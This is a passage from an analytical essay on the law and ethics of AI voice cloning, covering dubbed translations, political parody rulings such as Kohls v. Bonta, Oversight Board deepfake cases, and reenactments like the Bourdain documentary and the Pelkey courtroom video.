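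The ministry's explanation favours the first reading. Its answers to common questions, as summarised in ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling* (2026), exempt "translation of a speech or video into another language" if nobody manipulates the content. They list subtitles separately, which suggests that the ministry had more than subtitles in mind. But the summary doesn't mention cloned voices. Vikaspedia's explainer, *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, counts realistic voice cloning as synthetic information and lists multilingual content among the technology's benefits. A cautious platform could justify either labelling the clip or leaving it unlabelled.

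If the dub is exempt, these rules don't require anyone to label it. Otherwise, the companies whose services people use to make or share it are responsible for labelling it. Nishith Desai Associates' *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that they must put a prominent spoken disclosure at the start of synthetic audio and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata. The largest social media companies must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and try to verify the answers. A company that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content has failed in its duty of care and may lose its legal protection against liability for what users post.

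The exemption would not cover the dub with the transcription error, because the error changes the most material part of the sentence. The dub might also fall under the ban on content that misrepresents someone's voice or statements in a way likely to deceive. According to Vikaspedia, platforms have two hours to act on certain complaints, including those about impersonation, so the mayor could get the clip removed quickly if the platform accepted that a bad translation in her voice impersonates her.

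The exemption addresses an objection to the ministry's draft of October 2025. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, pointed out that independent journalists and other people with few resources rely on AI for captions and translation. Under the draft, their work could have counted as synthetic and needed a label covering 10% of it, which WITNESS thought would stigmatise legitimate content. The final rules also dropped the 10% requirement. But India's Election Commission kept it for campaign material, so a party that dubs its leader's speech may have to label a clip that the IT ministry would exempt.

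### Politicians who seem fluent

Eric Adams's phone calls show that an accurate translation can still mislead listeners. Adams said people had stopped him in the street to say they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin, the Associated Press reported. Nobody on the calls had claimed that he did, but listeners inferred it from the voice, as they would have from a genuine recording.

Critics object that a politician benefits when people falsely believe he speaks their language. Learning a language takes years, and a mayor who has done it for the sake of a community gives its members some reason to think he cares about them. With a voice clone, he gets the same credit without the effort. The doubts about Zohran Mamdani's Mandarin video suggest that people care whether a politician has actually learned the language.

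Adams replied that he had to run the city and reach people in languages they understood. That is a strong argument for translation, since a New Yorker who reads little English could easily miss a city hiring event advertised only in English. But a human interpreter or an ordinary synthetic voice could have delivered the same message. Albert Fox Cahn, who called the recordings deepfakes, accepted that the city needed announcements in residents' languages and objected only to the imitation of the mayor.

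People might listen to a mayor whose voice they recognise when they would hang up on a stranger, and a familiar voice makes it clear whose message it is. The city could have kept any such advantage and avoided the false impression by opening with a sentence such as "This is Mayor Adams, speaking through an AI translation." The case against a cloned translation is much weaker with that disclosure.

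At an event in Varanasi in December 2023, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke Hindi while Tamil speakers in the audience followed an AI translation through earphones. They could see and hear that he was speaking Hindi, so the translation didn't suggest that he knew Tamil. During the 2024 election, his party, the BJP, also posted his speeches online, dubbed into several other Indian languages in an AI version of his voice. Someone who came across one of those clips away from the party's account had much less evidence that Modi hadn't spoken the language himself.

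### Films, automatic dubs and the actors they replace

*The Brutalist*, a 2024 film whose main characters are Hungarian, involved a much smaller change. Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones learned and recorded their Hungarian lines, and the film-makers then used Respeecher's voice software to correct sounds that English speakers find difficult. The editor, Dávid Jancsó, a native Hungarian speaker, supplied some of the sounds from his own voice. When this caused an argument during awards season, the director, Brady Corbet, said the performances were the actors' own and the software had refined only certain vowels and letters.

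The actors spoke those words, with that meaning, on that occasion, and only parts of the sound were altered. Cinema audiences also know that actors pretend to be other people, so few would feel cheated to learn that Brody isn't fluent in Hungarian. But an awards voter who admired his accent has more reason to want to know.

Under the EU's current rules, repairing a few vowels in a film like this could count either as standard post-production, which the European Commission treats as harmless, or as simulating part of a performance, which it says is likely to mislead audiences. Even if the repair did create a deepfake, the film would need only the lighter disclosure for evidently fictional works. The ordinary labelling rules apply to a dubbed documentary, however, because it is mainly informative.

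Online platforms now dub far more videos than a film studio could. YouTube extended automatic dubbing to hundreds of thousands of channels in December 2024, and Meta launched AI translation for short videos on Facebook and Instagram in August 2025, starting with English and Spanish. Meta's tool imitates the creator's voice and can alter their lip movements. At launch, YouTube labeled its dubs "auto-dubbed," and Meta told viewers that Meta AI had translated the video. These notices are more useful than a plain "AI" label because they tell viewers that the original was in another language. Both services let creators review and remove dubs, and let viewers choose the original audio.

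People can check the translation in a dub of their speech only if they understand the language. A cookery teacher in Ohio who speaks no Spanish can check that the clone sounds like her, but not whether a teaspoon of salt has been translated as a tablespoon. If she approves the dub, she is trusting the software to have translated her correctly.

Automatic dubbing also makes it harder to tell who must label the speech for the audience. In the EU, the deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use the AI system and for how it is used, even without technical control over it. A professional creator who switches dubbing on and publishes the result fits that description. She may rely on the platform's labelling tool if its notice is clear enough. If the platform dubs her videos by default and she never checks, the platform seems to have made the decision.

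Accuracy and labels can keep audiences from being misled, but they don't settle dubbing actors' complaint, which is about labour. When a studio clones an American star's voice for the Spanish version of a film, the star may be happy, but the Spanish actor who used to dub the part loses the job. The 2023 contract between Hollywood studios and the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, makes this easier by letting producers adjust a performer's voice and lips for a foreign-language version without asking for consent again. Dubbing actors also worry that their recordings will train the systems that replace them. In early 2026, German dubbing actors began refusing work from Netflix over a contract clause that allowed such training. They want a say over how their recordings are used and payment for that use.

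### Accuracy, notice and approval

Accuracy should come first for any dub of a real person's statement. If the Spanish dub of a mayor's statement wrongly says that the library will close, labeling the dub as synthetic doesn't correct the mistake, and the mayor's approval makes it worse by giving it her authority. Somebody who knows both languages should compare the dub with the original recording before publication. A spot check may be enough for a cookery video, but not for a statement about public services or voting.

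Even an accurate dub can leave people believing that the speaker knows their language or recorded the message for them. A one-sentence notice prevents this with almost no effort, so there is little excuse for leaving it out, even if the law doesn't require it.

How much the mayor's approval matters depends on who is publishing. Her office shouldn't release anything in her voice without it. But news outlets have always translated politicians without asking, and the public would lose a good deal if politicians could veto translations of what they had said in public. Cloning the mayor's voice does add a risk to her, because listeners can blame an interpreter for a mistake but will probably blame the mayor for one they hear in her voice.

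An outlet without her permission can avoid most of this by playing a different voice over her original English and keeping the English faintly audible. Spanish speakers get the same information, nobody thinks she speaks Spanish, and a bilingual listener might hear the "not".

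## When does parody excuse putting words in someone's mouth?

A rule against cloning anyone's voice without consent would end most political parody in cloned voices, because politicians would allow the gentle jokes and refuse the ones that hurt. A news outlet can ask a mayor to approve a translation, but a comedian can hardly ask her to approve being mocked. Courts and regulators that want to protect parody instead ask whether the audience can tell that the target never said the words.

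### The test in *Hustler v. Falwell*

The best-known version of this test comes from the US Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*. The liqueur brand Campari had run advertisements in which celebrities talked about their "first time" drinking it, with an obvious double meaning. In 1983 the pornographic magazine Hustler printed its own version, an invented interview in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. In small print at the foot of the page, the magazine labeled it a parody that was not to be taken seriously.

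Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably read the page as describing actual facts about him, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the award. It held that public figures can't recover damages for the distress such a publication causes unless the publisher made a false statement of fact, either knowing it was false or recklessly ignoring that possibility. Hustler's wish to hurt Falwell made no difference. The page's outrageousness didn't either, because jurors would judge it by their own tastes.

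The library parody easily passes a test that covers only what the mayor announces, because no reasonable listener would believe that a library will lend only to geese. But a cloned voice can also create the false belief that she said it. A listener who gets the joke might still think the mayor made it herself at a council meeting. In the Hustler interview, one absurdity prevented both false beliefs, because a preacher who had done what the interview described would hardly have told a magazine about it.

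That mistake is harmless when the joke is about geese. But if the cloned voice joked about evicting the homeless people who keep warm in the reading room, the mayor could lose her job for seeming to find it funny, even if nobody took the plan literally. The test for synthetic speech therefore has to cover both the facts in the clip and whether the person spoke the words.

### What the EU means by "evidently"

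The EU AI Act requires labelling even for parody, but the duty is lighter for deepfakes that form part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The European Commission defines satirical works as those intended to criticise society, politics, business or public figures through humour, including irony and mockery. The deployer of the AI system decides whether a work qualifies, case by case.

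"Evidently" means that the audience can see what kind of work it is. The Commission interprets this strictly, so a work that could leave its audience unsure gets the ordinary label. A deployer can point to the work's style, such as its exaggeration, where it appears, and what the audience expects there. A work that both informs and entertains is treated as informative. A comedy programme that used a minister's cloned voice to explain a real tax bill would probably need the ordinary label, even if the explanation was funny.

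Works that qualify still need a disclosure, but it can take a form that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". As with any deepfake, people must get the notice by the time they first encounter the clip, so a notice that appears only after the punchline is probably too late. A line in the opening titles or directly above the clip would be safer.

This lighter regime can apply to a synthetic clip in an evidently satirical programme. Only content that could fool somebody counts as a deepfake, and such a clip could, because satirical programmes often play genuine footage of politicians. Viewers may recognise the programme as satire and still be unsure whether the clip is real. Disclosure lets them distinguish synthetic clips from genuine footage.

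The lighter rules affect only the label, so the mayor keeps whatever claims she has over her voice. An EU court would have to weigh those claims against freedom of expression.

### Kamala Harris and California's two laws

American law gives satirists more protection against the state, as California found when it tried to regulate political deepfakes. On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", published "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" on X and YouTube. The video altered the audio of a campaign advertisement for Harris, then vice president and a presidential candidate, so that an imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and described four years under "the ultimate deep state puppet".

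X's owner, Elon Musk, shared the video that day, and his post drew over 100 million views, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied that manipulating a voice in an ad like this "should be illegal". Newsom signed two laws on 17 September, and Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, as they recount in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

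One law, AB 2655, set up a system for reporting deceptive election content to large platforms and required them to remove it. Starting 120 days before an election, the other law, AB 2839, barred people from knowingly and maliciously distributing a realistic digital fake of a candidate that was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. Anyone who received the fake could sue, even over a repost. Satire was lawful if it carried a prescribed label.

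On 5 August 2025 Judge John Mendez found that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. AB 2655 therefore failed without any ruling on free speech. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars California from enforcing the law against X and the video platform Rumble, and leaves their other claims undecided. California had agreed not to enforce it against Kohls, the satirical website The Babylon Bee or the commentator Kelly Chang Rickert, who were also plaintiffs.

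AB 2839 failed on constitutional grounds on 29 August. In the court's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Mendez found that the law singled out speech by its subject, its viewpoint and its speaker. It punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, and it gave candidates and broadcasters easier terms than people like Kohls. (Brazil's ban covers fakes that help a candidacy as well as those that harm one, so it would escape at least the viewpoint objection.)

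A law that discriminates in these ways must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and cited the fake Biden robocall. But he thought that the state had less restrictive options:

- It could rely on existing laws, such as those on defamation, privacy and copyright.
- It could ban only false statements about matters such as the time and place of voting, or lies that actually interfere with voters.
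- It could let only candidates who had suffered harm sue.
- It could pay for public education, or leave the correcting to fact-checkers and tools such as X's Community Notes.

California also argued that its law resembled the established exceptions for defamation and fraud. Mendez disagreed, because AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm, while fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie or suffered an injury. The state's evidence that a speaker meant to deceive voters was also not enough, because the US Constitution protects some deliberate lies.

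Mendez's last alternative, correcting deepfakes, is the least convincing. California's expert said that political deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too fast for governments to counter, and Mendez preferred the plaintiffs' evidence that Community Notes and Grok, X's chatbot, could correct them at scale. That might work on X, but nobody can attach a Community Note to a phone call, and the New Hampshire robocall went out two days before the vote. The narrower ban on lies about voting would have helped the state's voters more, and it wouldn't have applied to Kohls's parody.

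The published version of the ruling, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), also lists vagueness as a separate ground for striking down the law. The court struck down the whole law because the parts that might have survived alone covered too little of the problem. Kohls's video had helped prompt the law, yet according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the state had been unable to say whether the video broke it.

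### How large a label may be

California argued that AB 2839 didn't censor satire, because satirists only had to add a disclaimer. In a video, the disclaimer's text had to be "no smaller than the largest font size of other text". Kohls's lawyers said a disclaimer of that size wouldn't fit on his videos.

In his 2024 order, Mendez suggested that a labelling rule "if narrowly tailored enough, could pass constitutional muster", and he left in force a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio-only recordings. In 2025 he wrote that the required disclaimers would "kill the joke" (Bloomberg Law, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'*, 2025), and this time he did not leave the audio requirement in force.

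A warning that covers much of a comedy video would spoil it, but a small label needn't. Hustler's page carried a disclaimer, and Kohls put "PARODY" in his title. Both did so by choice, and part of the constitutional objection to mandatory labels is that the government makes that choice for them. Still, their examples are evidence that satire can work with a label.

California appealed on 19 September 2025 to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to their lawyers' summary, the plaintiffs replied in March 2026, defending the ruling on AB 2655 and raising the free speech arguments that Mendez had left undecided for that law. The institute's account of the case ends there, with the appeal still open.

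### "Seems intended for comedic effect"

Kohls said openly that his video was a parody, whereas it was Meta that called the video of the Scottish councillor a joke. That video appeared on Facebook in November 2025 and showed the likeness of a Labour councillor who had supported housing asylum seekers. Her likeness says that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women", because white people do that too.

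Little around the video suggested comedy. It was part of an album described in the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026). A second video showed a protester with apparently AI-generated audio of him praising Antifa, a left-wing movement. The album also included an apparently genuine photograph of several women at a protest against the far right, with their names. The caption accused the councillor of tax evasion without offering evidence, and the user didn't disclose any use of AI.

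Meta decided that the video did not need to be removed or labeled. It wrote that the video "seems intended for comedic effect" and was therefore unlikely to seriously mislead the public about something important. Meta also pointed out that the post had drawn little engagement and had not appeared during an election or a crisis.

The Oversight Board's September 2026 order to remove the video as hate speech depended on the line about rape. Meta had read the line as a claim about some refugees, which its rules allow. The Board's majority read it as accusing refugees as a group of serious crime and predatory sexual behaviour. A minority objected that the video targeted the politician's supposed views, and that political speech deserves more protection.

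The fake was removed under the hate speech rule, which protects refugees but does little for the councillor. The same sentence would presumably have broken that rule if a user had typed it. If the fake had made her boast about fiddling her expenses, the hate speech rule wouldn't have applied. She would have had to rely on the misinformation rules, because the bullying rules give public figures so little protection.

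On misinformation, the majority of the Board thought the video of invented remarks by a politician should have had a High Risk AI label but could have stayed up. One minority wanted only the milder "AI Info" label. Another would have removed the video as misinformation because the harm was grave and Meta applies so few labels in practice. None of the findings in the Board's summary depends on whether the video was satire, so they offer little guidance on when parody excuses putting words in someone's mouth.

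### The Magyar video

Another case tests that question better but ended without resolving it. In November 2025 the administrator of a Hungarian political Facebook page posted an eight-second, apparently AI-generated video of Péter Magyar, then the main opposition leader. It showed him in exaggerated frustration about robocalls, which are common in Hungarian campaigns. The caption mentioned a real television interview that Magyar walked out of in 2024 and said the video showed why he had been "raging".

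The post drew more than 100,000 views, and 209 users reported it in under three weeks. Only one report went to review, where an automated decision left the post up, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026). Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) repeats the wording on comedic effect from its statement on the councillor. Meta added that the video had appeared well before the April 2026 election, which Magyar's party won.

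More than 1,400 of the roughly 3,000 reactions to the post were laughing ones. These may not mean that people recognized a joke, since people also laugh at a politician they believe is really losing his temper. The caption makes that belief more likely by connecting the invented scene to a real event. If a professional made such a post today, it would have trouble meeting the EU's test. The exaggeration suggests satire, but the caption claims to explain a real event, so a publisher couldn't be confident that the satire was evident to everyone.

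The Oversight Board announced the case on 23 April 2026 and had begun deliberating when the user deleted the post. With nothing left to restore or review, the Board closed the case in May and kept the public comments for later cases. Users can therefore end a case against them by deleting the post. The deletion removed the video, but it also meant the Board never ruled on Meta's claim that comic intent makes a label unnecessary.

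### The geese without the caption

Even an obvious parody can mislead when someone else shares it. Kohls disclosed in his title that the Harris video was a parody. When Musk posted the video, he called it "amazing" and did not repeat the disclosure, so people who watched it only in his post could easily miss it.

Suppose a professional comedian posts the parody about the library to her satirical account, with the caption "Parody: the mayor solves the library crisis". In the United States, the *Falwell* test protects her unless listeners could reasonably take the clip as fact. In the EU, the clip may not count as a deepfake. If it does, because the voice could fool some of her followers, the caption is probably enough disclosure for evident satire. Meta would require her to disclose the realistic audio but has no reason to apply a High Risk label.

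A neighbour then downloads the clip and posts it to a residents' group without the caption or the comedian's name. The group is already angry about the rumoured closure. Nobody there thinks geese will get library cards, but several people think the mayor is laughing at the residents.

Under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, perhaps nobody has to correct this. The comedian isn't responsible for an audience she couldn't reasonably foresee, and the neighbour only passed the clip on.

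California's AB 2839 took the opposite approach to fakes of candidates and made people who republished them liable too. That closes the gap but exposes people to lawsuits for sharing jokes, although the law's malice requirement would have protected someone who honestly thought everyone would get the joke. Mendez worried that malicious lawsuits would discourage lawful speech. A narrower rule could apply only to people who deliberately remove a notice or present the clip as genuine. Under that rule, the neighbour would be responsible if he cut out a spoken disclosure, but not if he merely forwarded the file as he received it.

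The comedian can also put a notice inside the recording, where it survives a repost better than a caption does. Absurdity in the recording works in much the same way. If the clone ended with the mayor honking, few residents would think that it came from a council meeting. Someone who trims the clip can still remove either one. A more prominent notice also interferes more with the joke's timing, so satirists have the most reason to resent the label that best protects later listeners.

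### Ruined jokes and pretend jokes

Satirists who oppose labels have their strongest case when a piece has to fool people briefly. A spoof interview may be funny because the audience takes twenty seconds to realise it is fake, and a spoken warning at the start spoils that. The maker could reveal the trick at the end, but anyone who stops listening early or hears only a fragment is left believing the interview was real.

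Campaigners against deepfakes worry about the opposite problem, that people will smear somebody and call it satire. Pamela San Martin, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, said that deepfakes are "increasingly being used to harass and silence women" in public debate, Constantin reports. The video of the councillor had only a small audience on Facebook, but the user who complained to the Board feared for her safety. An official who decides that such a video is probably a joke risks the safety of the person it depicts.

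One test is whether a clip still works when everyone knows the person never spoke the words. The line about geese does, and so does Kohls's video for people who share his opinion of Harris. The councillor video loses most of its force, because it worked as supposed evidence of what she thinks. The minority that saw it as political speech might argue that some of her opponents might still enjoy it as an exaggeration of her position, but those opponents could enjoy it just as much with a label.

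For most parody, then, a modest label does little harm and protects people who miss the joke. The case for a government requirement is weaker, particularly in the United States, because officials, who are often the targets, would decide which jokes had broken the rule. Private platforms have more freedom to require labels, since the First Amendment restrains governments. A platform could use a neutral notice like "AI Info" for satire and keep stronger warnings for clips likely to deceive.

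Meta's reasoning in the councillor and Magyar cases therefore seems backwards. It treated apparent comic intent as a reason not to label a video, but a label would have done much harm only to a deceptive video presented as a joke, since a real joke would still have worked.

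## When may a person's words be reenacted?

A reenactment is a synthetic performance of words that a person wrote, said elsewhere or approved, but did not speak in that recording. A parody can work even when everyone knows its target never said the words, but the maker of a reenactment wants the audience to accept the words as the person's own, so their source matters a lot.

Synthetic speech may use a person's own words, as when a voice clone reads out a letter the person wrote, or approved words, which somebody else drafted and the person agreed to. Families and film-makers also use the same software for imagined words, which they believe the person would have said. People call this reenactment too, although the person never said or wrote the words.

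Reenacting a person's own words is the easiest to defend, provided the audience knows that it is hearing a performance. If someone else wrote the words and the person approved them, there should also be some evidence of the approval. Words that someone only imagines the person saying should generally be spoken by whoever imagined them, not by a synthetic version of the person.

### The email reading under the rules

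In the email test clip, the mayor's cloned voice reads an email she really wrote. Suppose she wrote it to tell a colleague that the library would stay open, and a news outlet obtained the email and made the clip without asking her.

A British station could probably air the clip under Ofcom's rule against materially misleading an audience if the newsreader introduced it with "the mayor wrote". Without those words, viewers might think she had made a public promise, which matters if she had been refusing to make one. She could also complain about the use of a private email.

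If an outlet used a synthetic version of a person's voice to read out an email they wrote, the EU AI Act would require a label. Even if the words were accurate, the recording wouldn't be authentic, because the person never read the email aloud. The outlet could print the email without an AI label.

The platforms' disclosure rules would apply too, though Meta seems unlikely to add a High Risk label. If the mayor were a candidate, Brazil's ban would cover campaign use of the clip, and so would South Korea's in the 90 days before the election. A campaign relying on Michigan's disclaimer exception would have to state that the speech did not occur, and listeners could take that to mean she didn't write the email.

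So it helps the maker surprisingly little that the words are hers. Only Ofcom's test gives that fact much weight.

### Bourdain and Warhol

A scene in *Roadrunner*, Morgan Neville's 2021 documentary about the chef and television presenter Anthony Bourdain, caused public controversy. In the scene, the artist David Choe reads aloud an email from Bourdain, his friend. Partway through, Choe's voice fades into Bourdain's, saying that his life is going badly and asking whether Choe is happy. In a New Yorker interview quoted in Pixel Envy's *‘Roadrunner’ Contains Undisclosed Generated Re-Creations of Anthony Bourdain’s Voice*, the journalist Helen Rosner asked Neville how he had found a recording of Bourdain reading his own email.

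There was no recording. Neville had wanted Bourdain's voice for three quotations, and "I created an A.I. model of his voice", he said, according to The Week's *New Anthony Bourdain documentary controversially uses an 'A.I. model of his voice'*. The film didn't tell viewers, and Neville was confident that they wouldn't notice. "We can have a documentary-ethics panel about it later," he joked, as reported by Limbong, in *Artificial Intelligence Brought Anthony Bourdain's Voice Back To Life. Should It Have?*

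In Neville's favour, Bourdain wrote the words, and documentaries have long used actors to read dead people's letters. But audiences know that an actor reading a Civil War soldier's letter isn't the soldier. In *Roadrunner*, viewers could tell from Choe's voice that someone else was reading, but after the fade they no longer could. In the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *‘Roadrunner’ uses AI for Bourdain soundalike*, the documentary-maker Steve James asked why Neville hadn't just let Choe keep reading. For his own 2014 film about the critic Roger Ebert, James had used a voice actor who imitated Ebert to read from Ebert's memoir. An impressionist can also fool people, so whether a reenactment is acceptable doesn't depend only on whether it uses AI.

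The Counter's *Anthony Bourdain’s A.I.-generated voice has launched an important discussion in documentary filmmaking* separates two objections, that a dead man can't consent and that nobody told the audience. A third objection is privacy, because Bourdain, who died by suicide in 2018, had confided his unhappiness to one friend, and the film made him seem to say it aloud to strangers. *Enhanced Realism or A.I.-Generated Illusion?* (2022), a commentary in the Journal of Media Ethics, concludes that the news value of the recreated voice did not outweigh the problems of truth-telling and privacy.

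*The Andy Warhol Diaries*, a Netflix series released the following year, caused much less controversy despite using far more synthetic speech. Warhol had dictated his diary by telephone to his collaborator Pat Hackett, who published an edited version after his death. The director, Andrew Rossi, had the company Resemble AI clone Warhol's voice from about three minutes of recordings and combined the result with a performance by the actor Bill Irwin. Viewers learned from on-screen text that the voice was made with AI and that the Andy Warhol Foundation had given permission.

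The two productions differ in both disclosure and permission, so comparing them can't show which difference made the Warhol series easier to accept. Warhol also cultivated a flat, machine-like manner, so a slightly lifeless clone suited him, and he had dictated the diary himself. Still, an opening card in *Roadrunner* would have dealt with the complaint that Neville had tricked his audience, though not with the objections of relatives who didn't want Bourdain's voice cloned.

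### "Chuck Schumer's own words"

Political campaigns have less reason than documentary-makers to be fair to the person they depict. In October 2025, during a US federal government shutdown, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released an advertisement in which Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, appeared to say "Every day gets better for us". Schumer had said this to Punchbowl News, which published it only as text. The committee used AI to generate video of him saying it.

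The committee's spokesperson, Joanna Rodriguez, told the Associated Press, "These are Chuck Schumer's own words" (AJC, 2025). She added that the video let voters "see and hear how proud he is of his shutdown" (WUFT, *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI*, 2025).

That second remark undermines the first. No one could see or hear pride in the printed quotation. The software added a wide grin, made Schumer repeat the sentence, and placed him under harsh light in the halls of the Senate, a setting that NOTUS confirms was also generated. Viewers judging how Schumer felt about the shutdown would have relied on these generated details.

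The advertisement also left out what Schumer said next, which was that Democrats had expected health care to become the main issue and had prepared for it, while Republicans had thought Democrats would give in within a day or two. In context, "better for us" sounds more like a claim about bargaining strength than delight at the closure of public services. But this omission isn't a fault of the cloning, since the committee could have misled people in the same way by printing those six words on a poster.

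Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the committee could have shown a picture of Schumer with the quotation over it. That would have avoided the invented grin, but the quotation would still have lacked its context.

The committee disclosed the use of AI with a small, transparent "AI GENERATED" notice in the bottom right-hand corner, and YouTube added its own label. Farid thought people scrolling through social media could too easily miss the corner notice. It also covered far less than the tenth of the visible area that India's election rules require. American state laws that protect candidates shortly before a vote would probably not have helped Schumer, who wasn't up for reelection until 2028.

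Viewers would have learned only that software made the video, even from a large notice. They could easily have concluded that the words were real and the pictures merely illustrated them, which was the committee's position. A more useful notice would have read "Schumer said this to a reporter. His expression and tone are invented."

### What delivery adds

A reenactment can convey a person's argument without their voice. From 1988 to 1994, the British government barred broadcasters from airing the voices of representatives of Sinn Féin, the Irish republican party, and several other organisations. It did not bar their words, so broadcasters hired actors to speak them. Viewers had no trouble following the arguments of Sinn Féin's president, Gerry Adams.

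Someone who clones a person's voice to perform a real quotation presumably wants the voice to add something, such as sincerity or despair, since an actor or a caption could convey the words alone. In a reenactment, that addition comes from the maker rather than the person quoted. Bourdain's emailed question to Choe could have been weary, affectionate or desperate, and Neville chose the tone that listeners hear from the clone.

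Some additions are harmless. A familiar voice can keep a film from sounding like a lecture, and a neutral reading may add little else. I think a flat reading of a dull email about library hours is much more likely to represent the mayor fairly than a grinning reenactment is to represent Schumer fairly.

 The risk grows with the emotion in the performance and with how much the audience's opinion depends on it.

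### Imran Khan speaks from prison

Imran Khan, a former prime minister of Pakistan, had a better reason than most for using a voice clone, because he was in prison and couldn't address voters himself. In December 2023 his party, the PTI, played a speech of about four minutes in his cloned voice at an online rally. After the general election of February 2024, it released another to claim victory.

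The party said that Khan had passed notes to his lawyers, and that its staff had expanded them into a speech in his style and then generated the audio with ElevenLabs' software. Viewers saw a caption identifying the audio as an AI voice based on his notes.

That caption was unusually informative because it gave the source of the words as well as the voice. But other people could still have written much of a speech "based on his notes". Politicians routinely deliver speeches drafted by their staff, and few people object, because politicians show that they accept the words by speaking them. A voice clone doesn't provide that evidence, so although Khan approved the notes, he may not have approved every sentence his party built from them.

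The public's evidence that Khan had approved the speeches was mostly the party's word and their appearance on its own channels. A forger with a sample of Khan's voice could have told supporters to stay at home and claimed to have notes as well. The party could have strengthened its case by publishing the notes, or by having a lawyer confirm in writing that Khan had read and approved the final text. A live check that the speaker is present and taking part, like the one ElevenLabs now describes, stops impostors but would be difficult for a prisoner to pass, so it could also block speeches the prisoner had approved.

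### The victim who forgave his killer

Christopher Pelkey neither wrote nor approved the words that an AI version of him spoke in an Arizona court. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed him in a road rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which the AI version said he believed in forgiveness and could have been friends with Horcasitas in another life. Wales wrote the script and told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had wanted to sway the judge.

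The judge, Todd Lang, responded, "I loved that AI." He said that the forgiveness felt genuine and that, although the family had asked for the maximum sentence, he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for it. Lang showed some awareness that the words were the family's, telling them that they had let Pelkey speak "from his heart as you saw it", according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025). He then imposed the maximum, ten and a half years. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

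On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Horcasitas hadn't objected to the video at the hearing, so he had to show a fundamental error, and the court found one. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that the video presented "the imaginings of the victim's sister" as Pelkey's own thoughts. The judges could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but they had no doubt that it had played a role.

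The video opened with a disclosure, in which the likeness introduced itself as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that the state and the family argued on appeal that the video was clearly credited as his sister's work. But the likeness also called itself a true representation of who Pelkey was, and the judges concluded that "No disclaimer could cure that error."

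The appeal judges' reasoning shows that an ordinary AI label can leave it unclear whose opinions a video expresses. Everyone in the courtroom knew that the voice was synthetic, but the video obscured the fact that the forgiveness was Wales's idea of what her brother would have felt. The judges wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between the family's belief and the victim's own opinions.

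There are reasonable objections to the ruling. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reports that Maura Grossman, who studies AI in court cases at the University of Waterloo, had seen no major legal or ethical problem with the video, partly because a judge watched it and not a jury. Wales argued that families should have every opportunity to convey a whole life in a two-hour hearing. But a message of forgiveness can still be unfair to the man it forgives, odd as that seems at first. Lang's praise suggests that even an experienced judge can take scripted forgiveness as evidence of a dead man's character, and a defendant can't question a likeness about what it meant.

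The ruling leaves Wales free to express the same thoughts. She told Gault that she was prepared to read the script herself at the new hearing, which had no firm date as of early October. The court accepted the genuine footage of Pelkey in the video. His brother had read a statement that Pelkey really wrote. A clone reading only that statement would have been harder to judge, because the words would have been reliable but the delivery would still have been invented.

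The decision concerns fairness to a defendant facing prison, so it doesn't restrict a family that makes such a video for a memorial service. The mourners aren't sentencing anyone, and they probably know who wrote the script.

### How to signal a reconstruction

Broadcasters had to deal with staged scenes long before AI. Under the BBC's editorial guidelines, reconstructions should be based on solid evidence and be recognisable through a label or visual and audio cues. Under Ofcom's Broadcasting Code, broadcasters must present simulated news in dramas and documentaries so that there is no reasonable possibility of anyone mistaking it for actual news. The code's general rule against misleading audiences applies to other reconstructions.

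Viewers can recognize a traditional reconstruction because it usually looks different from the archive footage around it. The actor's face is different from the real person's, or the picture turns grainy. A good voice clone sounds the same as the archive recordings, so its maker has to add a difference on purpose.

The Archival Producers Alliance, a group of documentary producers and researchers who specialise in archive material, published voluntary guidance on generative AI in September 2024. The group asks film-makers to be open with audiences about synthetic material, keep records of it within the production team, and consider consent and the ethics of simulating real people. With such records, another film-maker looking for recordings of Bourdain's voice years later could identify the three lines that aren't his.

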